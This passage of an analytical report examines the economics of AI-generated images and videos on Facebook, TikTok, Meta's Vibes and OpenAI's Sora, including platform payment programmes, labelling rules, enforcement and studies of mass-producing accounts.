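DiResta and Goldstein identified generated images by eye, looking for mistakes such as a third hand and for a style shared across a page's pictures. This method finds careless producers more easily than careful ones. As they acknowledge, the 120 pages are not a representative sample, so the study cannot show what share of Facebook's images were generated.

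The pages studied had a median of 71,000 followers and a mean of about 129,000. One generated picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, which put it among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. A generated picture of Jesus as a crab got 209,000 interactions. Many commenters seemed to believe the pictures were real, and some congratulated children in generated pictures on the paintings shown with them.

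Follower counts don't reliably show a page's real audience, because some operators appeared to have bought followers or stolen a page that already had them. A touring band's page had about 9,400 followers until somebody took it over in December 2023, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting generated images. It gained more than 300,000 followers in a week. Of the 120 pages, 46 had changed their names, often from one about an unrelated subject.

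DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages into spam, scams and a third group that posted many unlabelled generated images without clear signs of manipulation. They inferred the owners' motives without interviewing them. The spam pages' motive was fairly obvious, because they sent people to websites full of advertisements. Some of the other pages seemed to want a large audience, but DiResta and Goldstein could not determine why. Payments from Meta are one possible explanation.

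### The producers that 404 Media traced

Five months later, Koebler (2024) reported in 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for such images. They learned the work from YouTube videos and from guides sold on Telegram, a messaging app.

One of the teachers, Gyan Abhishek, explained in Hindi how to earn the Performance Bonus. He showed a page with 112,000 followers that posted almost nothing but generated pictures of starving people and disasters. He stopped at one of an old man being eaten by insects. The picture had got 700 likes within a few hours. "They must have earned $100 from just this one photo," he said, because Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes.

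His claim is hard to believe. At his rate, the photo would have earned $70, and the kitchen picture with 1.9 million interactions would have earned up to $190,000. An average account in the 2025 programme would have needed only 1,850 likes to earn its $185 for the year. He also teaches people how to make money, so he has a reason to exaggerate how much they will make.

Lower rates could still support a producer in a poorer country. Suppose somebody could otherwise earn $250 a month (an invented wage), and their successful pictures get 700 likes each:

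| Payment per 1,000 likes | Likes needed to match the wage | Successful pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (Abhishek's claim) | 2,500 | 4 |
| $10 (invented) | 25,000 | 36 |
| $1 (invented) | 250,000 | 357 |

At $10, a producer who posts 30 pictures a day would need about one in 25 to succeed. Gizmodo reports that producers post dozens of images a day across as many accounts as they can. In a summary of *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, Koebler writes that the payments seem small by American standards but go further where the producers live. Some producers make each picture by hand on a phone, while larger operations use software to post automatically. Koebler tried the methods and found that they worked.

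A second page Abhishek showed had 113,000 followers, mostly abroad, and posted houses shaped like roosters and giraffes. He also advised his viewers to aim for an American audience, because advertisers pay more to reach Americans. As on YouTube, this makes sense for someone who earns from advertising, but it is unclear whether the bonus also paid more for American views, because Meta has not published the formula.

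### Three kinds of income

The two investigations describe different businesses that can use the same pictures:

| Source of income | Who pays | What the producer needs | What happens if Meta stops paying the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's programmes | Meta | An invitation and many views | Income ends |
| Outside links | Advertisers on another website | Clicks | Income continues |
| Scams | Victims | A few people's trust | Income continues |

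The spam pages in DiResta and Goldstein's study often put a link in the first comment under a picture. The scam pages posted pictures of attractive objects and implied that the objects were for sale. Fake profiles then approached people who commented, sometimes to ask for personal details.

Demonetising a page, YouTube's main response to mass-produced videos, therefore affects only the first of these businesses. To disrupt the other two, Meta has to remove the page or show its posts to fewer people.

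Sending readers to outside websites is still a large business on Facebook. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced 340 pages, run largely from Vietnam, that post invented news for people in Canada, the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The pages lead readers to websites that earn money through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges. Companies and public bodies that buy advertising this way can fund the stories without knowing it.

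Since the start of 2025, the pages have published 355,296 posts, which have drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or only about 270 per post. The business can work at that level because new stories cost so little to produce with AI and the network reuses one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts from the pages that covered Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported.

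### Reaching people who don't follow the page

A new Facebook page has no followers, but its posts can still reach people because the Feed, the list of posts on a user's home page, includes posts from pages the user doesn't follow. Facebook ranks posts partly by its estimate of how likely the user is to respond, so a few early likes or comments can help a strange picture spread. A comment calling the picture fake may help it as much as praise does.

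Meta expanded these recommendations to compete with TikTok, which shows people videos whether or not they follow the uploader. DiResta and Goldstein found in Meta's quarterly reports that recommended posts rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) puts them at 39.0% of American Feed views in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second.

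Clicking on generated images can also bring more of them into a user's feed. DiResta and Goldstein began to see more after clicking on some for their research, although two of their colleagues had seen such images before the investigation began.

Recommendations changed what was worth posting. One page in the study mostly posted links with sensational headlines before image generators became widely available, then switched to pictures. Links have since nearly disappeared from the Feed. Social Media Today reports that posts without an outside link received 86.5% of American views in the third quarter of 2021. By the second quarter of 2026, their share was 98.9%.

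The business in outside links may not have declined as much, because Meta counts a post as having a link only if the link is in the post itself. Its count may well miss links that spam pages leave in the comments.

### Meta's rules on spam and copying

Meta announced four sets of restrictions between April 2025 and December 2026:

| Date | What they cover | Penalty | Treatment of generated posts |
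|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Distracting or irrelevant captions; networks that share the same posts | No payment and less reach | No specific rule |
| July 2025 | Repeated reuse of other people's work | No payment for a time; less reach for every post | No specific rule |
| March 2026 | Copies with minor edits; reactions that add nothing | Less reach; repeat offenders can lose recommendations and payment | No specific rule |
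| December 2026 | Unlabelled realistic AI content | No recommendations | Allowed with a label |

Accounts that misuse captions can reach only their followers, according to Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025). This is a severe penalty for a page that depends on recommendations. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* points out that the announcement did not mention AI-generated spam.

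Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) defines unoriginal content as work that repeatedly reuses another person's posts without credit. Stealing a photograph of a wood carving breaks this rule, but generating a new picture of one does not. The rule may encourage people who stole pictures to generate them instead, since a new picture costs about two cents and duplicate detection won't find it.

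In March 2026 Meta clarified that work "filmed or produced directly by a creator" counts as original. Tubefilter pointed out that Meta did not say it considered AI-generated content spammy or low-quality. A person who writes a prompt could argue that they produced the result directly.

Meta's published enforcement numbers mostly concern problems other than generated posts. In 2024 it removed more than 100 million fake pages that existed to inflate follower counts, and 23 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators. In 2025 it removed more than 20 million impersonators, which presumably includes the 10 million it announced that July.

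In the first half of 2025, Meta penalized about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement. The penalties ranged from making their comments less visible to ending their payments. Meta did not say how many accounts stopped earning.

### The labelling rule of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Meta said it would no longer recommend realistic generated posts that lack a label. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that people whose posts are affected can add the label or ask for a review, and that those who repeatedly leave out labels face restrictions on their whole profile or page. A page that regularly shows an AI-generated person must carry the tag "AI-generated Page", or its posts will reach fewer people.

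Meta previously required labels on realistic generated video and audio but not on still images. The new rule also covers photorealistic images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Most of the images of kitchens, cabins and children in DiResta and Goldstein's study would now need a label. Images of Jesus as a crab might not, because Meta exempts obviously unreal content (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

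Facebook's rule gives producers more reason to disclose their use of AI than Spotify's does. An AI persona on Spotify loses its recommendations if it discloses, while a labelled post on Facebook keeps them. For example, a page might earn $1,000 a month, $800 of it through recommendations. If Meta caught half of the page's unlabelled posts and stopped recommending them, the page would earn about $600 by hiding its use of AI. It would earn more by labelling its posts, unless the labels reduced its income by more than 40%.

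Some producers may still prefer to add the label only after Meta catches them, at least until they risk a penalty on the whole page. Their choice also depends on how often Meta catches them. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) reports that Meta admits its detection makes mistakes and misses some content.

The rule still allows Meta to pay for generated posts. Meta can recommend a labelled picture, and its owner can earn from the views if Meta has invited them into the programme.

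### Whether the restrictions have worked

Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) reports that people watched about twice as many original reels in the second half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024, and credits the increase to Meta's efforts to promote original work. This is Meta's main evidence that those efforts are working. But if new AI-generated reels count as original, they could account for some of the increase.

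Meta's reports on widely viewed content are of almost no help in estimating how much of the Feed is generated. They list only the 20 most viewed posts in the United States each quarter, which make up about 0.03% of views. A mass producer can earn a living from thousands of posts that each get far too few views to make the list.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* describes how the company counts posts that carry an AI label. The count omits unlabelled posts, which are the most likely to deceive people. A better measure would be the share of Feed views in a random sample that go to generated posts, which Meta could estimate from its own records. Meta would also need to publish the share of its payments that goes to those posts.

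Meta's enforcement appears patchy. The pages in the network that Lavigne and colleagues traced recycled the same stories and changed their names in batches, which is close to the behaviour Meta said in April 2025 that it would penalise. The network's busiest day came more than a year later, on 4 May 2026, when it published 3,919 posts.

Payment penalties can also be short. What To Fix (2026), an organisation that studies how platforms pay people, examined the payment histories of 290 Facebook pages with a fact-checking group. Each page had been fact-checked at least ten times. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, 84% of the accounts that lost payment later regained it, some within two days. One account had received 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused its payments.

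These pages were chosen because they had often been fact-checked, and many may use no AI, so the 84% does not apply to producers of generated pictures in general. But it suggests that the loss of payment is often brief, which is a weak deterrent for someone with several accounts.

### Meta's position and its critics

Meta has never objected to generated posts as such. It responded to 404 Media's investigation by saying "We encourage creators to use AI tools to produce high-quality content", as long as they follow its rules, Sherwood News reported. Meta also runs Vibes, a separate feed of generated videos. Like Spotify and YouTube, it says it is acting against spam and deception, whichever tools people use.

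Social Media Today called it an apparent oversight that the April 2025 measures did not mention AI, but added that it might not suit Meta to restrict AI use while encouraging it. Like YouTube, Meta has little financial reason to act against harmless generated posts that people enjoy.

Other critics object mainly to Meta paying for the pictures. In *Beyond Content* (2025), Victoire Rio, who runs What To Fix, argues that regulators should examine how platforms distribute money as well as what they allow people to post. Cinque similarly separates the decisions about whether a post may stay up, how widely Facebook recommends it, and whether anyone gets paid for it. Declining to pay for a misleading picture mostly avoids the free speech questions that removing it would raise.

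Payments to creators matter more when a platform has fewer other checks on what they post. In January 2025 Meta said it would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States, and Nieman Lab warned that pages could now earn a bonus from the sort of viral falsehood Meta used to restrict. In response to such criticism, Meta says it disables earnings for people who break its rules and may remove repeat offenders from the programme.

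That reply has a timing problem. Docot (2026), writing from the Philippines in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, complains that corrections to AI-generated disinformation arrive after its makers have been paid. Meta could reduce this problem by withholding payment for any post that spreads unusually fast until a reviewer has looked at it. This would slightly delay payments to honest photographers, but it would probably prevent payments to people who invent disasters.

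## TikTok, Vibes and Sora: viewer controls and feeds of generated video

YouTube and Facebook decide how often people come across generated videos, while TikTok has begun letting viewers ask for more or fewer of them. In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each opened a feed of only generated videos.

### TikTok's slider

TikTok already let people adjust how often topics such as dance or sport appear in their For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that opens with the app. The company announced a test of the same control for generated content in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). TechSpot reports that the topic sliders have five levels. Even the lowest level does not block a topic, because TikTok wants to tailor the feed "rather than removing or replacing content in feeds entirely."

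TikTok was still describing the control as a test in July 2026, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026), and again in October, according to 黃's *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (2026). None of these announcements gives a figure for how much the slider changes a feed, so they don't show that it works. An outsider could test it by opening several new accounts, setting the slider to its lowest level on half of them, and counting the generated videos in each feed.

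### Metadata, watermarks and three billion labels

TikTok requires uploaders to label realistic generated videos, and it uses detection software to look for unlabelled ones. It also reads Content Credentials, standard metadata that many AI tools attach to a file to record how they made it. This metadata can disappear when someone edits the video elsewhere or uploads it again.

TikTok therefore began adding an invisible watermark that only it can read to videos made with its own AI tools and to those uploaded with Content Credentials. A video that lost its metadata before upload gets no watermark, so TikTok has to rely on its detector or the uploader's honesty.

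TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025 and more than 3 billion by July 2026. C2PA (2026), the coalition behind Content Credentials, repeated the second figure when it welcomed TikTok to its steering committee. The increase is nearly 7 million labels a day, though some may be on older videos. These figures count only labelled videos, though TechSpot reported the 1.3 billion as the number of generated videos on TikTok. TikTok did not give the total number of videos or the views of labelled ones, so the counts don't show the catalogue share or the consumption share.

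In November 2026, TikTok also opened a tool that checks an image or video for TikTok's watermark, according to *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Anyone can use it without an account. It is meant to recognise the output of TikTok's own AI features, so a file that tests negative could still have been made with another company's generator.

### Accounts that post generated videos in bulk

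In *Agentic AI Accounts*, written for the research organisation AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce generated videos. To find them, they opened a new TikTok account and trained its recommendations by watching generated videos to the end and skipping the rest. They then visited each profile daily from 13 August to 13 September 2025. The sample shows what TikTok recommends to someone who likes generated video, but cannot show how common such video is on TikTok as a whole.

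The accounts had uploaded 43,798 posts and collected more than 4.5 billion views, about 100,000 per post. A few viral videos often brought in most of an account's views. In the study's summary, all the posts date from the month of monitoring, but in the detailed results only 9,898 do. Those 9,898 posts average just under one per account per day, although one account posted 70 times in one day.

More than half of the posts had no AI label:

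| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Uploader used TikTok's label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Uploader mentioned AI in the caption | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok added a label | 347 | 1.4% |
| TikTok apparently judged the post not generated | 293 | 1.2% |

These figures cover about 25,000 of the 43,798 posts. The 1.4% slightly understates TikTok's own labelling, because TikTok had no need to label posts that uploaders had already labelled. It labelled 2% of the rest. TikTok introduced its watermark after the study, so it may label more posts now.

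10% of the accounts labelled everything they posted, and about 30% labelled nothing. One account, which posted invented news under the logos of broadcasters such as ABC, had 85 million views by mid-September and disappeared a month later. By mid-November, about 18% of the 383 accounts that the researchers first identified were gone, though some owners may have deleted them themselves.

An earlier AI Forensics study found that about a quarter of TikTok's top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health and #history contained generated imagery. Constantin reported that in June 2026 Kapwing classified 59% of the videos shown to new TikTok accounts as AI slop. The Executive Brief's *TikTok serves nearly 60% AI slop to new accounts, Kapwing study finds* explains that this share comes from the first 500 videos in the feed. Kapwing also analysed a separate sample of 10,742 videos from 20 popular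 categories. The 59% figure has the same weakness as Kapwing's YouTube Shorts result, because a feed quickly responds to what the tester watches.

Missing labels could also limit how much the slider removes. Suppose 59 of every 100 videos in a feed are generated and TikTok recognises 43% of them, the share of posts in the AI Forensics study that had a label or mentioned AI in the caption. If the slider removed all 25 recognised videos, 34 of the remaining 75 (45%) would still be generated. The slider could remove more if TikTok's detector also recognises videos that it does not visibly label.

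### Which generated videos TikTok pays for

TikTok shares advertising revenue with uploaders mainly through its Creator Rewards Program. To qualify, an account needs more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Each video must be at least a minute long, in high resolution, and reach 1,000 views. The same requirements apply to generated videos, but the minimum length excludes most of them because generators usually produce clips of five to ten seconds.

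Of the 354 accounts in the AI Forensics study, 129 had enough followers to qualify for payment. Of those, 89 also had enough views, and 62 of the 89 had posted at least one video longer than a minute. Only 13% of all the videos were eligible for payment. Facebook, by contrast, can pay a bonus for a single generated picture.

The minimum length also makes a qualifying video more expensive. Stanusch and colleagues collected generators' prices per second, from which the other columns are calculated:

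| Generator | One second | Ten seconds | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Wan 2.5, fast version | $0.08 | $0.80 | $4.80 |
| Google's Veo 3, fast version | $0.15 | $1.50 | $9.00 |
| Google's Veo 3 | $0.40 | $4.00 | $24.00 |

If TikTok paid 50 cents per thousand views (an invented rate), a one-minute video would need 9,600 views to cover its cost with the cheapest of these generators and 48,000 with the most expensive. Some uploaders reach a minute by joining two versions of the same story. In one video, a cat rescues children who have fallen into a hole, and then the story repeats with slightly different pictures. Many generators produce several versions of each clip anyway, so the repetition may cost nothing extra.

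Most of the accounts therefore had to seek other income. Thirty-eight advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles, and about a dozen posted advertisements or sponsored videos. Two of those switched to promoting health supplements and lost much of their audience.

In July 2026 TikTok said it would test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI-generated spam about politics, money and medicine. That could catch the supplement sellers and the invented news, but it would not affect most of the ten most-viewed accounts in the study, which posted videos of subjects like animals and toddlers.

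### How Vibes and Sora worked

Meta put Vibes inside its Meta AI app. *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps* reports that users could generate a video or remix someone else's. Meta also suggested prompts for users who had no ideas. OpenAI's Sora was a separate app for sharing ten-second clips. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* reports that users could scan their faces to appear as characters in the videos.

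Sora soon reached the top of Apple's App Store. About a million people a day used it at its peak, but that number later fell by more than half, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1 million in February, according to *Why Sora failed* by Sacra, an investment research firm. Sacra also puts the app's monthly users at around 5 million, compared with 2 billion for TikTok.

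These figures don't include how long people kept using Sora, but most people who downloaded it clearly did not go on to use it daily. Even if all of the roughly 500,000 remaining daily users had downloaded the app in November, they would have been only 15% of that month's downloads.

Meta has not published how many people use Vibes. TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos* reports that, according to Meta, Vibes had performed well and use of the Meta AI app had kept growing since the launch. People also use that app as a chatbot and to manage Meta's smart glasses, so its growth is weak evidence of Vibes' popularity.

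By February 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Social Media Today compared the app to a TikTok in which every clip is AI-generated. Meta said it would expand the app depending on what it learned, but it is unclear whether it has done so. Meta has continued to invest in the technology, and announced its own video generator in July 2026 in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.

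### What Sora cost and why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. The app shut down on 26 April, seven months after its launch, and developers lost access to the video model on 24 September, according to the schedule in PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on Sora*.

OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products that need a lot of computing power, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. Sora's researchers would instead work on simulating the physical world, to help develop robots. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that OpenAI was prioritizing business products while all the leading AI companies were short of processing power. OpenAI had reportedly already moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model for coding and business products.

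*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's loss at roughly $1 million a day, while Sacra estimates that generating the videos cost $15 million a day, or about $1.30 for every ten-second clip.

The higher figure seems possible only for Sora's busiest period, if at all. At $1.30 each, $15 million pays for 11.5 million clips, or more than 11 a day for each of a million users. In late 2025 OpenAI limited free users to six a day, as TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports. If 500,000 people had all made six, the bill would have been $3.9 million. A loss of $1 million a day corresponds to about 770,000 clips, or one or two per user, which is much more plausible for early 2026. (Paying subscribers and developers could have added to the total.)

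Sora's lifetime revenue was about $2.1 million, according to thehuman2ai, enough to cover two days of costs at the lower estimate. At Sacra's price per clip, a free user who made six videos a day would have cost OpenAI $234 a month. A $20 ChatGPT subscription, which included a limited number of Sora videos, would have paid for 15 clips.

### Who pays for the videos nobody watches

On TikTok, the uploader usually pays to generate a video, and TikTok sells the advertising. When a company runs a feed for its own video generator, it pays to generate every clip, including those only their maker sees.

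Suppose people make 1,000 ten-second clips at $1.30 each. Fifty of them get 10,000 views apiece, the rest get none, and advertisers pay $1 per thousand views. (The views and the advertising rate are invented.)

| | TikTok | Generator's own feed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $500 | $500 |
| Company's cost of generation | $0 | $1,300 |
| Company's result | $500 profit | $800 loss |
| Uploaders' cost | $1,300 | $0 |

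TikTok keeps the whole $500 because ten-second clips are too short to qualify for Creator Rewards. Like the other company, it still has to pay for storage and moderation.

A feed of this kind also needs people to watch far more than they make. At $1 per thousand views, a clip that costs $1.30 has to average 1,300 views. If the typical user makes one clip a day, then

**viewing needed = 1,300 clips × 10 seconds ≈ 3.6 hours per user per day**

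If generating a clip cost only 13 cents, the same user would need to watch for only about 22 minutes. A company with cheaper generation could succeed where Sora failed, and Meta already has a business selling ads. TikTok is taking on some of these costs with AI Cast, which generates clips starring digital versions of users and their friends.

### Demand when viewers know a video is generated

Everyone who opened Sora or Vibes knew the videos were generated. Sora's early popularity shows that millions of people were curious enough to try such an app, at least when it was free, but its decline suggests that far fewer wanted to use it every day.

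That is weaker evidence about watching than it may seem. Many people probably downloaded Sora to put themselves and their friends into videos, and may have left when the novelty wore off or when OpenAI limited how many videos they could make. Sacra argues people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, where the clips went viral, so some of Sora's viewers never needed the app.

Sora's closure is weak evidence about demand, because each clip apparently cost far more than it brought in, and a more popular Sora could have lost money even faster. Vibes has survived longer, but Meta can afford to keep an unpopular product running, so without user numbers its survival isn't evidence of a large audience.

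On TikTok, where generated videos compete with filmed ones, Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant correlation between a video's reach and whether it had an AI label. In the experiments with music, by contrast, an AI label made listeners less interested. The results may differ because TikTok viewers don't notice a small label on a video that is already playing, or because many generated videos, such as those of animated food, are obviously artificial without one.

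TikTok could provide better evidence from its slider by publishing how many people turn generated video up, how many turn it down, and whether they then spend more or less time in the app. People who open the settings are probably more annoyed by generated videos than most, so TikTok would learn more by also offering the choice to a random sample of viewers.
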